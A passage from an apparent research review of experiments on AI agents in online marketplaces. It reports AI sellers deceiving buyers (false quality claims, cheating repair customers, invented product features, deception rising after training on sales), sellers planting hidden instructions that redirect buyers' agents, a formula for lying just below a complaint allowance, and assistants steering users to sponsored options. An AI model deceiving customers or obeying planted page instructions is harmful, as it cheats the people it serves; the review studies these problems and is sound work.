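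Warrants have two advantages over ratings. Changing names doesn't help a liar, because the deposit is tied to the claim. Thin profit margins also matter less. If competition cut the high-quality price from $8 to $6, an honest sale would earn $2 and an unchallenged lie $4, but the threshold would still be 1/4. With ratings alone, the same price cut would make lying more tempting.

But a liar can skip the warrant. The simulated buyers bought everything, so a false claim without a warrant still earned the full $6. Warrants can separate honest sellers from liars only if buyers refuse to buy when a seller claims high quality without one.

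The reported profits suggest that the remaining liars may have done this. The 14 false sales per run earned $84, or $6 each. If the totals account for lost deposits, that is too much for any deposit to have been lost, so sellers didn't learn honesty by being punished. GPT-4o more likely changed its plans after reading about the penalty in its instructions, which explained it with worked examples. It's unclear whether a seller would react the same way to a rule buried in a platform's terms of service.

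The simulation also had a judge who was always right. A buyer gains on average from a $1 challenge that could win $8 if the chance of winning is above 1/8. If the judge wrongly sided with buyers more often than that, a buyer's agent could profit by challenging every warranted purchase, including those where the seller was honest. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) is about how to design reputation penalties for AI marketplace agents when the truth is unknown.

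Deposits also tie up money. If sellers had to fund them from the same $18 budget, each could make and warrant only one high-quality item per round instead of four. An established firm could borrow the money, but a small seller might not be able to.

### Did a price war break the warrants?

In further runs, Lei and colleagues sent sellers a message about financial trouble at the start and allowed them to talk to each other.

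| Message to sellers | False sales per run, ratings only | False sales per run, with warrants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Platform fees have risen | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Rivals have cut prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that a price war partly undermines warrants by reducing the profit from honest sales. This explanation is hard to accept, because the price war was only described in the message and the platform's prices never changed. Even a real price cut wouldn't have changed the 1/4 threshold, as long as the deposit stayed at $8. The number of false sales also varied too much between runs, with standard deviations of 6.6 and 7.8, to show whether the warrants stopped working.

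Surprisingly, bad financial news seems to have made sellers more honest. In the market without warrants, false sales fell by about 80% whichever message sellers received. Communication between sellers might explain the drop, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether sellers could also talk in the runs without a message.

### Warrants with human buyers

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, had already tested warrants on 250 people over about 5,000 rounds of product sales. They report that AI sellers deceived people and that warrants limited the deception. Lei and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with this one, describe the sellers as language models and add that honest sellers made more profit with warrants.

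A working paper from the same group, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), also has 250 human buyers and 5,208 rounds. But its sellers were seven scripted bots. One always cheated, for example, and another stayed honest until the last round. If both papers describe the same trial, that trial is good evidence of how people respond to warrants but weak evidence of whether an AI seller would choose to lie.

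Human buyers saw seven products per round and could buy up to three. They were more likely to buy warranted products, even though these cost 12 instead of 10, and the effect of a warrant was about twice that of ratings. Warranted products also made their first sale about three rounds sooner. This suggests that honest newcomers could use a deposit to win trust before they have any ratings.

Yet buyers were worse off overall in the market with warrants, and total sales were 11.4% lower. The researchers blame the higher price, since buyers had the same amount of money in both markets. Some people also lost the fee by challenging true claims in the hope of winning the deposit. In the all-AI market, a warranted item cost buyers nothing extra, which probably helps explain why everyone gained there.

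### One owner behind many sellers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) studied Sybil attacks in a simulated used-car market with twelve AI sellers and twelve AI buyers over 50 rounds. One owner controlled K of the seller identities. All K sold poor cars as better ones, and each wrote in its own style so that the listings looked unrelated. The researchers told this owner to deceive, so the experiment tests how well AI buyers defend themselves, not whether an AI seller would start such a scheme.

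In each round a buyer saw up to five random listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation. Reputation was the share of positive votes among the seller's last ten votes, and new identities started at 80%. When one of the owner's identities fell below 30%, the owner retired it and opened another.

With K = 3, fraudulent identities made up a quarter of sellers but took less than 5% of revenue. With K = 9, they made up three-quarters of sellers and took 10–17%, depending on which model the buyers used. Buyers using Gemini 3 Flash accepted fewer fraudulent sales than those using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Each setting had only three runs, so the ranking of models could easily change.

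These shares are small compared with the number of fraudulent sellers. Much of the damage came instead from lost trade, as Akerlof's lemons model would predict. Buyers made about ten bids per round with K = 3 but only six with K = 9, which Karten and colleagues attribute to buyers passing on suspicious listings. Cars from honest sellers were also harder to find. If every seller has one listing and K = 9, a buyer who sees five listings at random will see an average of 1.25 from honest sellers. About one time in six, the buyer will see none, and would go without a car even if it could detect every fraud.

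The buyers still made avoidable mistakes. Honest sellers had almost perfect reputations, while those of the fraudulent identities fell to 40–50%, but buyers didn't consistently use this difference, which they could see. Refusing every seller below 70% would have excluded the worst identities, though not the fresh ones at 80%. A cut-off of 90% would have excluded those too, but also every honest newcomer, which would be a harsh version of the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model.

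A few extra instructions helped buyers avoid fraud. Karten and colleagues gave some buyers the normal price range for each grade of car, warned them that some sellers lie, and told them to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and their own past purchases. With K = 6 and Gemini buyers, the fraudulent share of revenue fell by about 30%, while the volume of trade barely changed. Buyers went from losing heavily to roughly breaking even.

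Training also helped a little. The researchers trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model with downloadable weights, by rewarding it for spotting fraudulent sellers, getting good value and keeping the market healthy. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, and it bought from fraudulent identities 11% of the time. The four-point gain is small, since detection moved between 87% and 95% during training. But the number of fraudulent identities rose from three to about seven over the same period, so even holding steady was an achievement. The trained model never faced a fraudster that adapted to it, as a real one would.

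### Ratings built from payments

Karten's fraudster could replace a bad identity for free. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses this weakness for AI agent markets in general. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to make new identities worthless until somebody trustworthy has paid them. They use records of 66 million payments by agents on 16 blockchains (public transaction ledgers). The payments totalled $6.1 million, or about nine cents each.

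In this system, a provider's rating depends on who is asking. Suppose the student's agent has bought data from one provider for months, and some of that provider's other buyers also pay a second provider. Her agent then gives the second provider a rating, because a chain of payments connects it to one she already trusts. A fraudster could create a thousand buyers that all pay its own shop, but they would be outside her network unless they spent real money with providers she uses.

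Ramji and colleagues simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost an attacker 20% of those buyers' total spending, and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method that recommends whatever similar buyers chose. But a payment doesn't prove that the buyer was satisfied, since the fake reviewers whom Amazon sellers recruited through Facebook had also bought the product. Ratings based on payments should work better for cheap services that agents buy daily, where repeated payments suggest satisfaction, than for a laptop that someone buys every four years.

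### Repairs that the customer can't judge

It's much harder for a buyer to tell whether a repair was necessary than whether a laptop is slower than its listing said. Economists call services like repairs credence goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, play both the experts who sell such a service and their customers.

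Suppose the student's laptop won't start. There's an even chance that it needs a major repair, which costs the repairer $6, or a minor one, which costs $2. A major repair fixes either fault, but a minor repair fixes only a minor fault. A working laptop is worth $10 to her. Four repairers post their prices for both repairs, and four customers each choose a repairer or stay at home, which is worth $1.60 to them. Only the repairers can diagnose the fault. They can cheat by doing a minor repair when the laptop needs a major one (under-treatment), doing a major repair when it needs only a minor one, or doing a minor repair and charging for a major one.

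A repairer that cares only about profit always does the minor repair and charges for the major one. A customer who expects this has a 50% chance of getting a working laptop, worth $5 on average, so she will pay no more than $3.40. Prices in the game are whole dollars, so theory predicts a price of $3.

GPT-5.1 started well above that. In 50 single-round markets, repairers with no stated goal charged about $8 for a major repair, all of them planned to cheat, and no customer went to them. In 15 markets that lasted 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers were buying repairs by the fourth round, but the repairers kept cheating.

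GPT-5.1 cheated without anyone telling it to be selfish, probably for several reasons. In its instructions, the two sides were "Player A" and "Player B" and its task was to find a strategy, so it may have treated fraud as a legitimate move in a game. Repairers who cheated also lost few customers, because customers chose mainly by price. And prices fell so low that the average customer paid about $4.66, which meant an honest repairer would have lost more than $1.30 on each major repair.

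The customers' focus on price is clear in another version of the game, where they could see which repair they got and the repairer had to charge the matching price. In single-round markets, repairers told to maximise their own profit charged about $5 for the minor repair and $9 for the major one. They would have made $3 on either, so they had no reason to choose the wrong one. Customers could have expected to gain $3, but none came. Repairers with no stated goal charged about $4 and $7, which made the minor repair more profitable and gave them a reason to do it every time. Every customer came to them, although customers could expect to gain only $1, less than the value of staying at home.

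### When customers can recognise the repairer

In half of the 16-round markets, customers could recognise repairers from earlier visits. This reputation was private, since customers couldn't see what had happened to other customers. The table shows how often a customer with a major fault got only the minor repair. The human figures come from Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's 2011 experiment, in which people played nearly the same game.

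| Repairers | Under-treated, repairers anonymous | Under-treated, repairers recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise own profit | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

Recognition made repairers with no stated goal slightly more honest, and had no effect on those told to pursue profit. Everyone knew how many rounds there would be. In theory, that removes the incentive to protect a reputation, because a selfish repairer will cheat in the last round regardless, so it gains nothing from protecting its reputation in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

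The effect of recognition on income depended on what repairers were told to do. With no stated goal, recognition raised the total income of all eight players from $14.60 to $20.20 per round. When repairers were told to maximise profit, it cut total income from $15.20 to $9.80, and customers earned about half of what they would have by staying out of the market. Erlei and Meub attribute the rise partly to the drop in cheating, and the fall to customers who kept buying despite their losses.

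A simpler explanation is that the mix of customers' faults differed between conditions. Selfish repairers hardly ever fixed a major fault, so income depended heavily on the share of customers who had one, which should have been 50%. The reported incomes, prices and cheating rates imply that, with no stated goal, about 37% of customers who bought a repair had a major fault when repairers were anonymous and 27% when they were recognisable. With profit-seeking repairers, the shares were about 31% and 53%. If the share had been 50% in every condition, recognition would have raised total income from about $10.70 to $12.70 with no stated goal, and from about $10.10 to $10.80 with profit-seeking repairers. Private reputation therefore probably didn't harm anyone, but it did little to restrain profit-seeking sellers.

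The same problem affects the paper's other income comparisons, including its finding that letting customers see the repair made some markets less efficient, but the cheating rates are more reliable.

People also cheated a great deal, but less uniformly. Human customers also spread out across the repairers, so those with any customers averaged about 1.5. The AI customers mostly chose the cheapest repairer, which typically served three of the four, so a single dishonest repairer could cheat most of the market in one round.

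### Liability and stated goals

Erlei and Meub also tested a liability rule, under which repairers had to fix the fault. Every customer then brought in their laptop and got it fixed, whatever goal the repairers had. But repairers with no stated goal charged about $8 for any repair, which left customers with $2 rather than the $5 that theory predicts under competition. Erlei's *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) had similarly found in an earlier simulation that even repairers told to maximise the joint payoff overcharged, because moving money from the customer to the repairer doesn't change the total.

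A one-sentence instruction about goals changed repairers' behaviour more than any reputation rule did. Repairers told to care about fairness or about the joint payoff rarely under-treated anyone. However, those told to maximise the joint payoff set prices so low that they lost about $0.80 to $1.10 per round, a loss that would soon lead a business to drop the instruction.

Repairers could better afford to be fair when customers could see which repair they got. In those markets, fair repairers earned $0.85 to $1.15 per round, while profit-seeking ones earned $0.54 to $0.85. But all four repairers in each market had the same goal. A fair repairer competing with three cheats would have to charge more than they did for a major repair, and customers who shop by price would probably leave.

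### Comparing the three markets

Lei and colleagues told GPT-4o to maximise profit, and 13% of its sales were false. GPT-5.1, given no goal, cheated nearly every customer with a major fault. The newer model may be better at spotting a profitable strategy, in which case the GPT-4o results understate how much today's stronger agents would lie for a profit-seeking owner. But the rules also differed. GPT-4o's sellers risked bad public ratings, while GPT-5.1's repairers could upset only one customer at a time. Separating the two explanations would require running the same models in both markets.

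The buyers in the three experiments had different weaknesses. Lei's bought everything, Karten's became cautious but misread the ratings, and Erlei and Meub's favoured low prices. Karten's sceptical instructions suggest that some of these weaknesses are easy to fix. Buyers' agents that act on ratings would also give sellers a reason to care about their ratings, an effect that neither of the other two experiments really tested.

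Fixed prices probably make Lei's market look more favourable to honesty than a real one. Every honest high-quality sale there earned $4, while competition among the repairers pushed prices below the cost of a major repair. A seller that expects to go bankrupt has little reason to protect its reputation. Karten and colleagues saw the same price-cutting in a separate market where nobody could lie. Five firms sold an identical good, and each shopper compared three of them. Of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash, 87% went bankrupt, mostly after undercutting each other below cost. The bankruptcy rate was 67% for firms run by GPT-5.4 and zero for those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Bankruptcies became more common when shoppers compared all five firms.

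Deposits and liability did more than ratings in these experiments, but enforcement was perfect in both cases. Lei's judge never made a mistake. Erlei and Meub's software removed the option of leaving a fault unfixed, so no customer had to prove anything or take a repairer to court. Real enforcement is slower and more error-prone, and it may not deter a seller that can disappear before the case ends.

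## Experiments on product claims and advertising aimed at AI buyers

Unlike the judge in Lei and colleagues' simulation, the operator of a real marketplace usually learns that a product claim is false only when a buyer complains. Meanwhile, an AI seller can add a feature to its listing in a second, and an AI buyer may choose the product because of it.

### Sellers that invent features

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues measured how often AI sellers do this. They built a marketplace from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands and gave each brand an AI merchant. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true attributes, then wrote a listing. The researchers withheld the rest of the attributes, which the merchant could leave blank or guess.

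The merchants were told to list only attributes that the product had. When they were under pressure to compete, 63–80% of the attributes they added were false, depending on the model and the kind of pressure. This percentage excludes attributes the researchers supplied, so a listing with ten supplied attributes and one invented one counts as 100% false. Merchants invented very little when their product was distinctive, and much more when rivals sold nearly the same thing.

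Rewording the honesty instruction didn't reliably help. When merchants were told to win at all costs, the share of false claims was 82–99% with no honesty instruction and 43–93% with one. The most effective wording warned that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty. It cut the share to 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48% for GPT-4.1 mini, but only to 72% for Llama 3.3 70B and 81% for Gemma 3 27B.

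These rates partly reflect how the researchers applied the pressure. One version told merchants that their only objective was to beat competitors. The other ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily read as permission to ignore the honesty rule. Many firms might write the first instruction, but few would write the second. All four models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow an honesty rule more consistently.

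Lying was effective, though. Yang and colleagues showed AI buyers two listings for the same product, one honest and one padded with invented features. With just one invented feature, Gemma chose the padded listing 80% of the time, and the other three models chose it almost every time. The buyers had been told to judge value from the listed attributes and price, and they couldn't check either listing, so their choices aren't evidence of poor reasoning. A careful person with the same two listings would probably choose the longer one too.

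### A penalty based on complaints

Yang and colleagues propose a penalty that a platform can calculate without knowing which claims are true. In each round, the platform lowers a seller's reputation by

P = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

D is the share of buyers who complain. Only the share above τ counts, which allows for satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. The seller's current reputation, r, runs from 0 to 1, and buyers see it as up to five stars. The number λ makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, and c sets the overall severity. Reputation also recovers a little each round.

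In the experiments, the allowance τ was about 7.5% and λ was about 3.6. Suppose c is 0.5 and 17.5% of buyers complain, which is 10 percentage points above the allowance. A five-star seller loses 0.5 × (1 + 3.6) × 0.10 = 0.23 of its reputation, or 1.15 stars. A 2.5-star seller loses 0.7 stars.

The harsher rate for trusted sellers rests on the assumption that buyers scrutinise them less, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. That is plausible for people, but an agent that tests every laptop on arrival would report a worn battery whatever the seller's rating, and λ should then be close to zero.

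The allowance made the most difference to honest sellers.

| Rule | Sales that an honest seller kept |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| Yang's penalty | 100% |
| Three older rules for tracking complaints | 96% each |
| Flat penalty on every complaint | 91% |
| Yang's penalty without the allowance | 89% |

Small shops might do worse than this. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, an honest shop with 20 sales in a round has about a one in four chance of getting at least two complaints. Two complaints would be 10% of its buyers, which exceeds the allowance. A shop with 1,000 sales would almost never exceed it by chance.

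A seller that understands the rule can also lie for free by keeping its complaints at the allowance. Suppose a share p of misled buyers complain, a share q of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the platform sets the allowance at (1 + m)q. The seller can then mislead a share of its buyers equal to

mq / (p − q).

If p is 55%, q is 5% and m is a half, the seller can mislead 5% of its buyers without losing any reputation. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, this hidden harm was 2.3% in the standard setting, 8.8% when only 30% of misled buyers complained, and 12.5% when mistaken complaints rose to 20%. The scheme fails completely when p, the share of misled buyers who complain, falls to the allowance. In the example, that happens at 7.5%, where the formula lets the seller mislead all of its buyers.

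The harsher rate for trusted sellers doesn't help here, because it multiplies excess complaints and this seller has none. If buyers do complain less about trusted sellers, those sellers can hide the biggest lies. For instance, a five-star seller whose p was 15% could mislead a quarter of its buyers without a penalty.

The language-model merchants overshot when the researchers told them about the allowance and asked them to stay just below it. Between 47% and 77% of their added claims were false, and they lost their reputations. However, a seller could use ordinary code to do the calculation.

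Unlike a warrant, this penalty doesn't require anyone to rule on a particular claim. But it protects buyers only if they avoid badly rated sellers. Demand in this simulation fell automatically when a seller's rating fell, whereas Karten's AI buyers often overlooked poor ratings.

### Warnings, lost sales and a reminder

A penalty alone barely made merchants more honest. Those that lost stars and sales kept making up product features at almost the same rate as those that faced no penalty.

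Merchants lied less when the researchers added a note after each fall in reputation, telling the merchant that something it had changed in its last listing was hurting it and that it should reverse the change. If the note did not stay in the merchants' memory, they went back to lying once their ratings recovered. When it did stay, the share of added claims that were false fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed models. Another group of merchants saw a permanent statement that unsupported claims lead to complaints, lower ratings and lost sales. They often mentioned this in their reasoning, but about half of their added claims were still false, compared with 6–31% for merchants that kept the note.

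Yang and colleagues conclude that models respond more to a bad consequence they have experienced than to one they have only read about. The note is a weak test of that because it also contains instructions, which a merchant could follow without understanding why buyers complained. If the refurbisher's agent added an honest warning about battery wear, and its rating then fell because of a late parcel, following the same note would lead it to remove the warning.

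Someone also has to add the note to the instructions of the seller's agent. A platform controls its ratings but usually not those instructions, and a firm has a reason to add the note itself only if it wants to keep its rating.

### Training sellers on what sells

Firms could also train a model on sales results, which might teach it to lie even if nobody intended that. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for real Amazon electronics, and 20 simulated customers said which they preferred. The researchers then trained each model on the winning pitches. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

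Pitches for a watch case show how training can lead to an unsupported claim. The original model's pitch didn't mention the material. After training on winning pitches, the model's pitch referred to "high-quality materials". The pitch from the version also trained on comments described the case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

The headline result pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the first method, Llama's win rate against its untrained version was 6.3 percentage points above an even split, and deceptive pitches rose by 5.7%. With the second, its win rate was 5.9 points above an even split, and deceptive pitches rose by 14%.

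Deception was also rare to begin with. The 14% rise took it from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or from about 23 to 27 of the 1,024 test products, and an increase that small could easily be chance. Four extra deceptive pitches can't explain much of the increase in sales, so the model must have learned mostly honest ways to persuade. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive without selling noticeably better.

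The wider pattern is more convincing, because harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons across sales, election and social media tasks, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. A firm that trained a model on millions of sales would put much more pressure on it to sell than this experiment did. If false claims sold better and refunds didn't count against them, the training would reward those claims directly.

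### Labels, badges and places on the page

A seller that doesn't want to invent features can pay for a better position or try to earn a badge. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured how much each helps in a mock online shop. They showed AI buyers eight products at a time and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels. The table's baseline is a product that a buyer would choose 10% of the time.

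| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add the platform's "overall pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Claims of scarcity had little effect or made AI buyers slightly less likely to choose a product. Sponsored labels also slightly reduced a product's chances. Both results fit the idea that AI buyers recognize sales tactics and resist them. But a sponsored listing also gets a better position, which can help a product far more than the label hurts it. Moving one product from the bottom corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it. A platform could therefore charge more for a good position if it left off the label, so it has a reason to hide that the seller paid.

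The badge gives platforms a different kind of power. When Gemini was the buyer, a seller could raise its price by 138% after getting the badge and keep its share of sales. The badge shows what the platform prefers but not why, so a buyer's agent can't tell whether the platform gave it for quality or for high commissions.

A rating 0.1 stars higher offset a 67% higher price when GPT-4.1 was the buyer and a roughly 25% higher price when Gemini was, which gives sellers a strong incentive to buy fake reviews.

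MIT Media Lab researchers found that AI shoppers responded far more strongly than people to price, ratings, product order and short persuasive messages. A shopper should respond to price, but the effect of the messages is more worrying because they changed agents' choices even between otherwise identical products.

Instructions reduce some of these biases. When Allouah and colleagues told buyers to ignore position and prioritise price, the badge lost much of its influence, but position still affected their choices. Position also had an effect when the buyers received a plain text list instead of a page, so shops can't remove this bias just by giving agents a data feed.

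More reasoning may help too. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared AI shoppers with data on human ones, using five models and 7,000 shopping sessions. The agents inspected more products than people did and depended less on ranking. They tended to skip products in the middle of the list, but less so when they reasoned more. Sellers' incentive to be honest therefore depends partly on shoppers' budgets, since a cheap agent gives sellers more reason to pay for position and less reason to improve the product.

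Agents are also less willing to inspect product details when doing so takes more effort. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes another test by the same researchers, in which eight models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when their instructions were vague and each inspection had an artificial cost. A seller could exploit this without lying by spreading the relevant details over many pages.

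### Fast replies and too many options

In most of these shops, only the buyer was an agent, but *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with agents on both sides. Customers' agents looked for Mexican restaurants or building contractors that met the customer's needs. They could search, ask businesses questions, receive offers and pay. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase had value only if it met every requirement, such as the right dish and outdoor seating. If it did, the customer gained that value minus the price.

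When the researchers gave each buyer the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Buyers did worse with ordinary search, where going from 3 results to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results.

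This is a problem for the argument that agents will reward good products because they can compare everything. Easy comparison only helps if the agent compares the products and then picks well.

Buyers also strongly preferred the first offer they received. They accepted it 60–100% of the time and rarely took the third, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10–30-fold advantage for replying first. The smallest gap was 4.5-fold, for GPT-4.1 choosing contractors. The size of this advantage in real markets is uncertain. In a related test of search order, the three businesses were identical. If that was also true here, buyers lost nothing by taking the first offer, and the result doesn't measure how much quality they would give up for speed.

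A buyer that stops at the first acceptable offer misses any better ones that arrive later. Sellers then have an incentive to say yes automatically, before checking their stock or the item's condition, because that is the quickest reply. A buyer's agent could avoid this by waiting a minute and comparing all the offers that arrive, much as batch auctions do in share trading.

Search position had little effect on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in this market, although it did affect GPT-4.1 and Gemini in the Columbia shop. Perhaps position matters less when the buyer can question sellers before choosing.

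### Fake awards and fake deals

Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses lie in their descriptions. Some invented awards or customer reviews, while others spread fear about competitors or planted text disguised as an instruction to the buyer's agent.

| Buyer's model | Invented awards, reviews and scare stories | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
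| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect |
| GPT-4o | Raised payments to the liar | Often redirected every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Raised payments to the liar, especially awards and reviews | Often redirected every payment |

The stronger models resisted most of these tactics, but they had no outside source to check an award against, so they may have given all awards little weight rather than recognised the fake ones. An honest restaurant would then gain little from mentioning a real award. To reward honest claims, a buyer has to respond to real awards and ignore fake ones, and this experiment didn't test whether the models did both.

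A more recent test suggests that fake bargains still work on many models. *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips and only Claude Opus never bought the fake deal. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

With that many trips, the 37% average is unlikely to be due to luck. But the variety of deals matters more than the number of trips, because thousands of repeats with the same fake deal would reveal little about how agents respond to other scams. Testing an agent's judgement requires genuine bargains as well as fake ones, since an agent that refused every large discount would match Claude Opus's perfect record and still be a poor shopper. The purchase rate also depends on whether an agent believes it is allowed to return without buying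 anything.

There is some evidence of the same problem outside experiments. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that AI bots have accidentally sent shoppers to shops run by scammers. In F-Secure's *Cozy sweater, cold scam*, a tester from the company described a sweater from a suspicious advertisement to ChatGPT. ChatGPT found the shop and repeated its story of a 70% off retirement sale with six sweaters left, though it also mentioned some bad reviews and suggested paying by credit card. An agent with permission to pay might have bought the sweater. This is only one case, and F-Secure sells protection against scams, but it shows that an assistant can find the warning signs and still pass on the sales pitch.

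### Writing for AI readers

Firms have spent decades adjusting their pages to rank higher in search engines, and they now have a reason to do the same for language models. Much of this work is honest and useful. A refurbisher might move the battery figure from a photograph into the text, state the exact laptop model, or answer the questions that buyers' agents usually ask.

Allouah and colleagues tested how much rewriting a product's description could increase its market share among AI buyers. They ran 200 shopping trips to see which of eight products an AI buyer chose. They then gave an AI seller the results and asked it to improve one product's description without inventing features. When they repeated the trips, that product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

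Three-quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference. The rest had large effects, including gains of 22 points for a mousepad and 24 for a phone cover. Sellers may therefore try many versions and keep the few that work.

Some of the gain may have come from false claims, since a similar instruction didn't stop Yang's merchants from inventing features. Even if every rewrite was true, shoppers didn't necessarily benefit. The product and its price hadn't changed, so the extra sales came from better explanation or from a quirk of the model. Much of the advantage would probably disappear if every seller rewrote its listing, but a seller that refused to do so might still lose customers. Updates to the buyer's model also shifted market shares, so sellers would have to keep testing.

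The most dishonest way to advertise to AI agents is to give them hidden instructions. A seller could put a sentence on a web page, where people won't notice it, that tells agents to choose its product. This can work because a language model reads both its owner's request and the page as text, and it can mistake a sentence on the page for an order. Unlike a false claim, the instruction doesn't have to persuade anyone that the product is good. Developers can generally reduce the risk by training models to treat web pages only as information, and by having separate software check payments against the user's request. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 suggest that training can help a great deal, but a seller could still succeed with a single method that works on a popular model.

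Advertisers are also starting to use channels that people don't normally see. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that deliver ads through MCP, a standard agents use to connect to outside tools. An agent may be the only reader of such an ad, so a misleading one could run for a long time before a person saw it and complained.

### Assistants that earn money from ads

A seller can also pay the company that runs the buyer's assistant, which may be easier than fooling the assistant. OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in early 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves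 Ads* (2026) describes a language model that works out what the user wants over several messages, runs an auction, and places the sponsored result.

According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), Google also uses both the question and the generated answer to choose ads for its AI Overviews, and Microsoft uses signals from the conversation. The student who explains that her laptop died before an exam reveals how urgently she needs a new one, which is valuable information for a seller.

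ChatGPT's ad revenue in August was equivalent to roughly a dollar a year per weekly user. A typical commission on one laptop could be far more, so companies that make assistants will be more tempted to steer shoppers if they start earning a share of sales. The risk of losing users' trust restrains these companies only if users can tell that the advice has got worse.

A payment that changes an AI's answer is a bigger problem than an ad next to the answer. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington tested this kind of influence by asking 23 models to help book a flight, with instructions that gently favoured a sponsored airline whose flight cost about twice as much. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) reports that 15 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

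The AI buyers in Allouah's study slightly avoided sponsored products, whereas most of these assistants promoted them, probably mainly because their instructions came from different parties. In the mock shop, the model worked for a shopper, and the sponsored label was just information about a product. In the flight test, the company running the assistant had told it which airline to prefer. A model that tends to avoid sponsored products can therefore still promote whatever its operator sells.

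Users can sometimes undo the steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment with ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and added short user requests. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average for the open-source models, and to zero for OpenAI's. As the title suggests, asking for a comparison table is enough, perhaps because the higher price is easy to notice beside the lower one. But this relies on a person reading the table. If the assistant also makes the purchase, it can choose the sponsored flight without showing anyone the alternatives. An operator could also protect its revenue by rewriting the assistant's instructions to cover requests for tables.

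Future steering could be harder to notice. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes selling advertisers influence inside a model, with more of its artificial neurons adjusted for stronger influence. It would also charge advertisers for making answers less useful. Even so, shoppers would have no separate ad to ignore, and every sentence in the recommendation could be true.

The company that makes a shopping assistant may also own the shop. In *Sorry, mom. The shopping bots suggested a bathrobe for Christmas*, Soper and Day (2025) describe new features of Amazon's assistant, Rufus. Because Amazon blocks outside agents, a shopper who wants an AI's help inside its shop has to use one that Amazon controls. Amazon gains if Rufus recommends a product that Amazon stocks over a better one sold elsewhere. This doesn't prove that Rufus does so, and researchers have paid much more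 attention to sponsored products than to assistants that favour their makers' shops. Researchers could test for this directly by asking Rufus and an independent agent for the same items, then comparing the total prices and how well each item fits the request.

Lawmakers have started to regulate chatbot advertising by focusing on children. *Monetizing Intelligence* notes that US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven large AI companies about advertising in 2026 and introduced a bill to ban chatbot ads aimed at minors. The bill would not stop an adult's shopping agent from earning money from sellers.

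### Stated facts and checked facts

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be much harder to persuade than people, which would leave sellers competing on facts. Experiments already seem to support part of this prediction. In the Columbia shop, scarcity claims and sponsored labels didn't help sellers, while price and ratings had large effects. In Magentic Marketplace, the strongest models mostly ignored invented awards. Wadi and Ma similarly conclude that a product's displayed attributes may matter more to agents than its position.

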